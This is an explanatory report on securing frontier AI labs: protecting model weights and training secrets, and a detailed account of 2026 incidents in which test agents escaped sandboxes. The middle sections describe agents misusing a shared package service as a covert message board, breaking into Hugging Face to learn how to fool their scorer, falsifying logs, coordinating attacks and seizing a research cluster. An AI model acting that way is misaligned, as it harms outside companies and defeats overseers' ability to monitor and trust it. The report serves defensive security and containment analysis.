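Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored on a disk or sent between computers. But a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't inspect.

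In the arrangement RAND recommends, the environment generates an encryption key and never releases it. The company encrypts the weights so that only this key can decrypt them. The environment accepts only code that the company has audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the answer, and has no function for sending out anything else. A thief who copies the stored file gets unreadable data, and so does an administrator with full control of the server.

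Experts who disagreed about almost everything else at SL4 agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. In mid-2024, however, RAND considered the technology for AI chips too immature for general use, and the available versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware. An insider could also defeat confidential computing by getting bad code approved and signed, so the second signature is still necessary.

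SL5 includes a stricter version for models that have to serve users. The company would store weights only inside sealed, tamper-proof devices, similar to those that protect the internet's most important cryptographic keys. Each device would run or fine-tune the model but have no way to output its weights. RAND knew of no such device for AI. Designers would have to work out how thousands of devices could share one model's weights during training, and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from a long series of fine-tuning results.

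### Suppliers

A company's own precautions don't help much if it installs someone else's compromised software. The Discord group got access to Mythos partly through a weakness in a tool that one of Anthropic's suppliers used. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material has to be as secure as the company itself, and RAND would extend the checks to systems such as air conditioning.

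At SL4, the company allows only approved programs on machines with access to weights. RAND thinks that popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review because it relies on so many smaller components by different authors. Securing it or writing a replacement would take a great deal of work. The existing SLSA standard helps confirm that a program came from the supplier's build process. It doesn't show that the supplier's code is free of malicious content, and the company still has to check each component of the program separately.

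Hardware is even harder to secure. RAND wants experts to audit the internal code of every device, and names network cards and AI chips as particularly large gaps. At SL5, the company would use only software and hardware that it made itself or that an extremely reliable source, such as a national security agency, had recommended. Very few companies could do this without a government's help.

### Limits on outgoing data

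Model weights are big, and that gives the defender a real advantage. If a company limits egress from the place where it keeps them, a thief inside the network needs time to get the file out. The same limit would slow a model that tried to copy itself. The time is

days needed = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) × fraction copied ÷ bytes allowed out per day

A model's weights are made up of numbers called parameters. One trillion parameters, stored at one byte (eight bits) each, take up 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Copying that file out takes 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second, and 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

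A company could also set the cap at the system's normal traffic, so legitimate work continues as before. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 10 days to take the file from a service that sends 100 GB a day, and 1,000 days from an internal system that sends 1 GB a day. Whether the cap is useful therefore depends largely on how much the system has to send.

Compression shortens these times. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will copy only four bits per parameter, because models compressed this much still perform decently. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities. Together, these two reductions would shrink 1 TB to 125 GB.

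| Cap on outgoing data | Full file, 1 TB | Four-bit copy, 500 GB | Quarter of a four-bit copy, 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 1.2 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 100 GB a day | 10 days | 5 days | 1.25 days |
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | 500 days | 125 days |
| 5 per cent of the full file a year | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
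| 1 per cent of the full file a year | 100 years | 50 years | 12.5 years |

The last two rows use RAND's example limits. The 1 per cent cap is for SL3, as one option for researchers who want to run their own code on the weights. The 5 per cent cap is for SL4 and covers every connection to the protected system. The company enforces it with hardware, such as cables that can't carry more. Because an attacker could compress the weights or copy only part of them, RAND tells companies to calculate their caps as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size. For the 1 TB model, the SL4 cap would then be 5 GB a year instead of 50, and even the 125 GB copy would take 25 years.

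Some of RAND's examples are inconsistent for a model of this size. It suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than ten years to take even the 125 GB copy, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 GB in a year, which is 60 per cent of the full file and far above the 1 per cent limit. RAND also equates 400 kilobytes an hour with about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is nearly 900. At SL5 it allows 50 GB a month out of a completely isolated network, which is more than the SL4 cap unless the model is larger than 12 TB. But several people have to approve each SL5 transfer, so the amount matters less.

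The experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both could be right, depending on how much output a system needs to produce. A token is about four bytes of text, so 50 GB a year allows about 34 million tokens a day, or about 70,000 answers of 500 tokens each. That is plenty for many research teams but far too little for a popular chatbot. A company could produce more by running many separate protected systems, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap, but a thief who got into several could combine what each one leaked.

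A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so RAND pairs it with disabled USB ports and bans on phones and storage devices near the hardware. The approach assumes that powerful models stay large. RAND says rate limits might stop being practical if the theft of a much smaller model became dangerous.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Algorithmic secrets are easier to steal because they are small. A 5,000-character description of a new training method would take 45 seconds to send under a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. An employee could also explain it over the phone, and some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to slip out in a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how hard it is to steal.

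A training recipe may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who developed it. A company can keep weights off laptops, but its researchers can hardly work without having their ideas on their computers. Outsiders can also sometimes infer a method from a model's speed or behaviour without breaking in.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for stealing algorithmic secrets, six of them new. The new ones include former employees, people who coax information out of staff in conversation, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. Amateurs could use several of the vectors because they rely on carelessness, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The experts considered human intelligence (information obtained from people) the most serious threat.

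A coding assistant with access to a company's entire codebase may also reveal a secret to an employee who isn't supposed to know it. Training a model on internal documents could have the same effect, so the report already restricts the use of secrets as training data at ISL2, the second of its five insight security levels, which correspond to the levels for weights.

These secrets can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date would need nearly three times as much computation to match a rival. But the estimate covers progress across the whole field, much of which was public, so it shows the value of being up to date and can't be used to price any one company's secrets.

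A stolen method stays useful for longer than a stolen model, but the thief needs chips, data and engineers to use it. A company may reasonably choose different security levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods.

### Compartments, and what they cost researchers

A company that can't keep all its secrets in one safe place can still limit how many people know all of them. It can do this through compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work into areas and giving each employee access only to the areas their job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the central principle for protecting algorithmic secrets.

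An imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, chooses training data and needs to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, she asks on Slack and a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1, she reads the recipe in the other team's files, which are open to every employee who logs in. At ISL2, she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs.

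At ISL3 each area has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone cleared for the recipe writes a version of the answer that leaves out the method, and software logs the transfer and looks for unusual patterns of requests. At ISL4 two people have to approve the answer. The company marks Dr Chen's copy so it can trace a leak, and encrypts each area with different keys so an intruder who takes over all her team's servers still learns nothing about the recipe. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary in a separate building, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it to her team on a storage device.

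An attacker who wants everything now has to break into each compartment separately. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of breaking into four compartments is 0.3^4, or less than 1 per cent. But this overstates the protection, because a thief rarely needs everything, and one good training method is worth having by itself.

Researchers may wait days for an answer that once took a minute, and they will probably ask fewer questions. AI research often depends on combining ideas from different areas. For example, a change in the data can alter which training method works best. But at ISL5, nobody is allowed to work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. ISL5 also rules out remote work on secret methods, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL4 and ISL5 to reshape how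 a company operates, but do not estimate how much research would be lost.

The experts consulted generally agreed that strong measures work and are expensive, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. People from intelligence work mostly considered soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money.

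### Can anyone stop a determined state?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of its experts thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to the top operations of the most capable states.

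The pessimists can point to past break-ins at American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, which all had strong reasons to keep intruders out. States also collect zero-days, software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. An earlier RAND study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, found that such a flaw stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after its discovery. A state that has already paid for its tools and staff can attack one more company at little extra cost. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they know of never become public.

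Still, a determined state may put very different amounts of effort into a theft. By RAND's definitions, a leading state can run more than 100 routine operations a year, but only a handful with top priority. To steal from a company that had reached SL4, the state would have to use one of its top-priority operations, with perhaps ten times the people and 100 times the budget of a routine one, and neglect some other target. A few states might do this for a frontier model, but most could not, so the company would have far fewer possible thieves.

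Delay has some value even if it doesn't prevent the theft, because a model loses much of its worth as better ones appear. A slower theft also gives the company more time to notice. If the company has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the outflow on any given day, it has about a 10 per cent chance of catching a theft that takes 10 days, and a 71 per cent chance for one that takes 125 days. Assuming the same daily chance in both cases is generous to the company, because a slower outflow is harder to detect, and even Google overlooked Linwei Ding's first uploads for over a year.

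An AI Frontiers article describes Los Alamos, the secret town where American scientists designed the atomic bomb, as a possible model for an AI project, citing its fences, separated working groups and monitored communications. The article doesn't mention that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there, passed detailed information to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. That was four years after the first American test, since the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium. This delay is more reassuring about the theft of AI training methods than of weights, because a thief would need chips and engineers to use a stolen method, but only enough chips to run a stolen model.

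Slowing theft and raising its cost is most worthwhile when the aim is to protect a commercial or national lead. The case for it is much weaker if a model's abilities are so dangerous that a single theft would be a disaster, because the theft could still happen. The company might then have to keep the model disconnected from the internet, or not have it at all.

Security measures can also slow a company's research enough to cancel out the lead they protect. If strict compartments slow research by a fifth, the company loses about ten weeks of progress a year. They help it stay ahead only if they prevent thefts that would have shortened its lead by more than that. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes a foreign attacker who has to stay hidden. A company would find it significantly harder to protect its weights and code from its own government if that government were prepared to use its powers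 against it.

Companies have to decide before they know which of these cases they are in. Shielded buildings, vetted staff and checked supply chains can take years to arrange, while a new model may take only months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise any company that might need ISL4 or ISL5 to start on the slowest parts early, even if it isn't sure it will use them.

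## How does a defect inside a laboratory cause harm outside it?

A defect starts inside a laboratory's network, so unlike a thief, it does not have to find a way in. It gets out through connections that the laboratory made for ordinary work, such as downloading software or sending updates to customers. The harm grows with how far the defect reaches, how often something triggers it, and how long it takes someone to stop it.

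AI developers have particular reason to worry about frequent triggers, because they may run tens of thousands of agents at once. Suppose a sandbox has a flaw, and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding and using it. A developer who ran a single agent would probably never learn of the flaw. With 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one gets out is about 86 per cent. If that agent can tell the others how it got out, they can use the flaw without having to find it themselves.

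### Older failures in ordinary software

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the early internet. The program usually left a computer alone if it already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake the presence of a copy to keep the program out, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often. Copies accumulated on the same machines, many of which became too slow to use. The usual estimate, little more than a guess, is that the program infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time.

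The WannaCry attack started with a leak. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue, a tool that used a flaw in Windows to take over computers remotely, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. On 12 May attackers used it in a program that spread by itself, encrypted people's files and demanded payment. The program hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and England's National Health Service estimated that it had to cancel over 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many owners had not installed it. A researcher, Marcus Hutchins, largely stopped the first version that day by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

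On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. No attacker was involved. The file referred to a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20, so it tried to read a value that wasn't there and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many stayed down until someone repaired them by hand, because withdrawing the file didn't fix them.

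In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) asked how this differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped from a laboratory. One difference is that the worm had a few fixed ways of getting into a computer, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for new ways out after engineers had closed the first.

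### The package service that connected everything

OpenAI was training several research models that spring and testing what they could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and many of the sandboxes had no internet access and no approved way to contact other agents. But agents often need to install packages (ready-made pieces of software) for their tasks, so OpenAI ran a package service inside its network, a JFrog product called Artifactory. All these sandboxes were connected to the service, which could fetch a requested package from the internet and keep a copy for the next agent.

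OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the main events as follows.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to the package service for the first time | |
| 12 May | Left a first message there for other agents | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | On-call staff investigated on 27 June and let the test continue |
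| 4 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |

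The trouble began with broken tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried and failed to make the package service fetch them. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data. It left a note in the service asking any other agent to upload the file, although it had judged in its chain of thought that this was unlikely to work. It didn't need a security flaw to leave the note, because OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials that let them store files there. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

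The agents needed a flaw to reach the internet, and by 26 May, partly using information from the improvised message board, they had found one that made the service send requests on their behalf. The 27 June alert was therefore a good chance to stop the problem. The staff on call traced the activity to a security test and even identified the message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

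The responders on 5 July took stronger action. They found that someone had administrator control of the service, took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board. But the leaders did not understand how important the board was, and the late-May warning had not reached them. After the repair, they let the same models return to the same kind of task. Agents were online again shortly after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. Later that day they began leaving messages in folder names.

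Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely accepts this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have". "Should have" seems right at least for 27 June, when the responders had already found both the test and the message board.

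### The break-in

The agents used the exposed credentials to upload datasets that exploited flaws in the way Hugging Face processed such uploads. They eventually ran their own code on 41 of the company's dataset servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and messaging system. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of linked machines in under 13 hours.

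Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of roughly 160 an hour. The agents worked partly from an application that a customer of another company, Modal, had put online without requiring a login. They used accounts on four outside services in all, so the defect affected companies that had no part in the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its own role only on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents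 had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

A delay of a few hours in responding mattered a lot on the last day. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool. About an hour later, they gained full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

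The known damage to Hugging Face's customers was small. The agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also modified a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but the proposal was closed without reaching the live site. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so a successful change could have done much more harm, including to people who had never dealt with OpenAI. The agents' goal probably limited the harm at least as much as any barrier did.

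### Safeguards that were missing

OpenAI had several layers of protection, but two of the most important, isolating agents from each other and from the internet, relied on the same package service. The service was supposed to provide software without allowing either kind of contact. When agents learned to misuse it, both layers failed at once.

OpenAI had deliberately turned off other protections. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do. It therefore ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests to its public products, the fuller instructions that steer those products, or the system in which a second model reviews risky actions. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, because a refusal shows little about whether the model could have done the task, but it requires an especially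 good sandbox.

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, it called the test environment "highly isolated", which makes the absence of monitoring harder to defend. A chain-of-thought monitor is a program that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble, without interfering with the measurement. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It later concluded that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach.

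Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. A less capable victim might not have noticed it, and OpenAI's own alert came six days after the intrusion had ended. The attack had weakened before Hugging Face shut it down, because many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, think something outside the agents ended their runs. They found no sign that OpenAI had meant to stop the attack, which it did not yet know about.

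### What the agents were trying to do

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. OpenAI let them spend six days on its premises and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

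Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task as one that some OpenAI model had solved. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of all the tasks cannot work in the intended way, which is more than the 22 per cent that no OpenAI model had solved.

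Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to learn how to hide their cheating. Both companies had first thought that the agents went there to steal answers. But within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the benchmark's paper, and believed that a scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating. They hoped that records from earlier tests on Hugging Face would help them understand the scorer well enough to fool it.

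An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives overlap. But OpenAI agrees that many agents kept attacking after they had the correct flag. Its scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it for full marks, and continuing the attack didn't improve their score.

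The agents were surprisingly organised. One long-running agent assigned work to hundreds of others, directly or through intermediaries. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information. Others checked with the group before doing something drastic. When one asked whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset to request access, another vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security. The agent that vetoed the email had found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

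Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, mostly to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they received. In these tests, the recorded output of a command differed from the real output. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These statements can both be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, or if OpenAI did not count the small tests. OpenAI ought to explain which is the case, because future monitors will depend on such records.

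The investigation has other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, although the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their count of the agents involved is probably about right, because they could trace messages to transcripts, but their classifications of motive are less certain.

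### Incidents at other developers

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws before they could reach the internet. Escaping a misconfigured test may take much less skill, because the mistake can leave a way out from the start.

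Meta and Google also had incidents involving misconfigured tests, and in both cases the contractor was Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Because a shared contractor can make the same mistake at both laboratories, these incidents are weaker evidence about AI models in general than two unrelated failures would be. They are better evidence that a supplier can increase a defect's reach, as one did when access to Mythos leaked. Another case involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, so technology companies aren't the only ones at risk.

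### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

One explanation for the Hugging Face incident is that OpenAI built a bad test that gave agents impossible tasks, plenty of time and a flawed shared service, and then didn't monitor them. OpenAI's technical report tends toward this explanation, attributing the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious while exploring what it could do.

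The best evidence for this explanation is a later experiment in which OpenAI measured how often models compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It tested them first with the simple instructions it uses in research, then with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The production setup cut the rate by more than a factor of 100. If the same model behaves so differently in different setups, its training alone can't explain the attack.

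In the earlier example of 20,000 agents, a hundredfold cut would reduce the chance of at least one escape from 86 per cent to about 2 per cent, but running 100 times as many agents would bring it back to 86 per cent. OpenAI also calls these experiments preliminary and says that the tendency "can" fall this much, which may describe the best result rather than the average. It doesn't name the models it tested, and it stopped running the main research model on 25 July, so the result may not apply to the model that mattered most. Its accounts also differ on whether the production setup was that of ChatGPT or of Codex, its coding product.

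The other explanation is that the models were misaligned, and the bad test merely gave them an opportunity. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that, as training went on, agents probed their surroundings outside the permitted limits more often, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose too. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, so training made it more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Earning a reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking.

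Wijk and colleagues report that agents often wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. They found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another decided that this particular attack was out of scope, but continued after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were carrying out the attack. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

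A few agents refused to take part, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off joined it. This share is more worrying than the attackers' share of all the agents OpenAI launched (700 out of tens of thousands), because most of those agents never found the board and so never had to choose whether to join.

I think the bad test explains the escape well. The agents could get out through the package service, and they looked for a way out because their tasks were impossible. The test doesn't explain as well why so many agents carried on after writing that they shouldn't. Customers also often ask for things that can't be done, and a model that responds by attacking another company is defective even if someone should have written a better task.

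The events were also probably not rare. Agents had misused the package service since April, in several training runs and tests. On 19 July a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. The incidents at other developers also suggest that such events are not rare, although misconfigured tests partly caused those incidents.

The two explanations overlap, because the research model learned some of its bad habits from engineering mistakes, namely broken training tasks and rewards for cheating. On this view the model is itself a product of the defect, and engineers have to fix the training as well as the sandbox. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Better training alone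 is not enough either, because no developer can yet show that its training has removed such habits, and with a weak sandbox nothing would catch any that remain.

People who disagree about the cause may still agree that nobody at OpenAI wanted this to happen. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent by OpenAI. Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion. A court convicted Morris under that law because he meant his program to enter other people's computers, even though he didn't mean to do damage. No one has shown that a person at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot, and possibly the last one.

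Researchers could test how much each cause contributed. They could give the research model solvable tasks in an equally leaky sandbox, and then impossible tasks with the production instructions. If it behaved well both times, the bad test would be the main cause. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to have access to training data and to experiments that remove parts of it, which could show where the behaviour came from. Wijk and colleagues could do neither, because OpenAI did not let them run the research model and the causes in training were outside their remit. OpenAI has kept copies of the model in restricted storage, so the experiments are still possible.

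## How is a powerful model isolated, and does the isolation hold?

Until developers can show that training has removed a model's unwanted behaviors, they have to limit what the model can reach while it runs. Computer scientists began studying how to do this decades before any AI model was powerful enough to require such limits.

### From Lampson to Bostrom

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program doesn't pass the data on. An operating system can block the program from writing the data to a file or sending it in a message, but the program could also hide the data in something it has to send out, such as a bill. Lampson's hardest case was the covert channel, which carries information through something not designed for communication. For example,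 a program could work hard for one second and rest for the next, and another program on the same computer could read the pattern from changes in the computer's speed.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the program can't call any other program. Few useful programs can work that way, so Lampson also considered letting a confined program call others if those were trustworthy or also confined. The package service that OpenAI's agents misused in July 2026 was neither trustworthy nor confined.

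In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's confinement problem to AI and proposed rules for communicating with a superintelligent system. He claimed only that confinement might delay the harm. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy asked how to safely test such a system, since a capable one may have reasons to tamper with the test, copy itself to the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. The three researchers wanted a container that would hold even if nobody knew the system's goals or abilities.

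In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that isolation would hold for long. He argued that it depends on human guards, whom a sufficiently clever system might persuade or trick. The system might also send signals by physical means its designers hadn't thought of. Guards can reduce both risks by allowing less communication, but a system that can't communicate at all is useless.

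OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the scorer of their test in July, much as Babcock and colleagues had feared, but they didn't have to persuade any guards to let them out.

### The barriers around a running agent

The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. Its weights sit on separate chips and produce text, and another computer carries out any commands in that text inside the sandbox. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. An agent that escapes from one doesn't take its weights with it, but it may get closer to the machines that hold them.

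The innermost barrier is a restricted process. An operating system runs each program as a process, and can limit which files it reads or changes and whether it uses the network. *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains how this works in OpenAI's coding product, which runs on customers' own computers. By default, an agent can change most files in its project but can't use the network. It can also read many files outside the project, because ordinary programming tools need them, so it may come across passwords. It could also change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI could prevent both problems with stricter limits, but then the agent couldn't do much programming.

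All the processes on a computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces these restrictions. A flaw in the kernel may let an agent remove them. The next barrier is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still controls only the simulated computer and needs another flaw to reach the real one. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends this separation for coding agents. Developers often use microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly.

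The network perimeter surrounds the virtual machines and blocks traffic between the whole cluster and the internet. If an agent takes over the physical computer running its virtual machine, that computer should still be unable to reach the internet. OpenAI now uses all of these barriers together.

None of these barriers helps much if agents can use a service that crosses them, as the package service did. OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them.

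Agents may need a password or key to use the services that remain. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* advises customers to keep such credentials outside the sandbox and to assume that code inside will use everything it can reach. The agent sends its request without a password, and a trusted program outside the sandbox adds it and forwards the request. That program can block unrecognised requests, and the agent has no password to pass on to other agents.

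Finally, models have to learn to search and browse, so OpenAI has replaced the live web with what it calls an "offline world", a large indexed collection of saved web pages. If an agent attacks a website in this collection, it reaches only the saved copy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents keep their browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised.

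Outsiders have no agreed way to tell a strong sandbox from a weak one. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that many sandboxes are badly built and that a properly configured one would have changed the course of the July incident. It favours a scale, first published in March 2026, that scores each layer's strength from 0 to 4. A layer scores 1 if a program can ignore it, 2 if only an operator can change it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. The scale would help buyers compare products, but it rates only the design, so a layer that the kernel enforces would score 3 even if the kernel had an undiscovered flaw.

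### Why one failure must not be enough

In August OpenAI adopted the rule that one compromised workload or supporting service must not, by itself, let an agent reach the internet or another internal network. For example, if an agent takes over a log-collection service that can connect to any internet address, the agent can do the same, bypassing the other barriers. To follow the rule, engineers could add a separate filter that lets the service contact only one approved address, so that the agent would have to defeat the filter as well.

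The October version of the rule is written for a more determined agent. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

The benefit of several layers depends on how often they fail together. Imagine three layers that each fail in 1 per cent of runs, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of runs, or once in a million. Real layers are seldom fully independent, and reliability engineers allow for this by assuming that a fraction β of each layer's failures has a common cause, which disables every layer at once. If each layer fails with probability *p*, then

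probability that all three fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^3

If β is 5 per cent, the first term is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, and the second is less than 1 in a million. Over 100,000 runs, the developer should expect about 50 complete failures, compared with 0.1 if the layers were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
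| 1 per cent | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 per cent | 59 | 50 | 50 |

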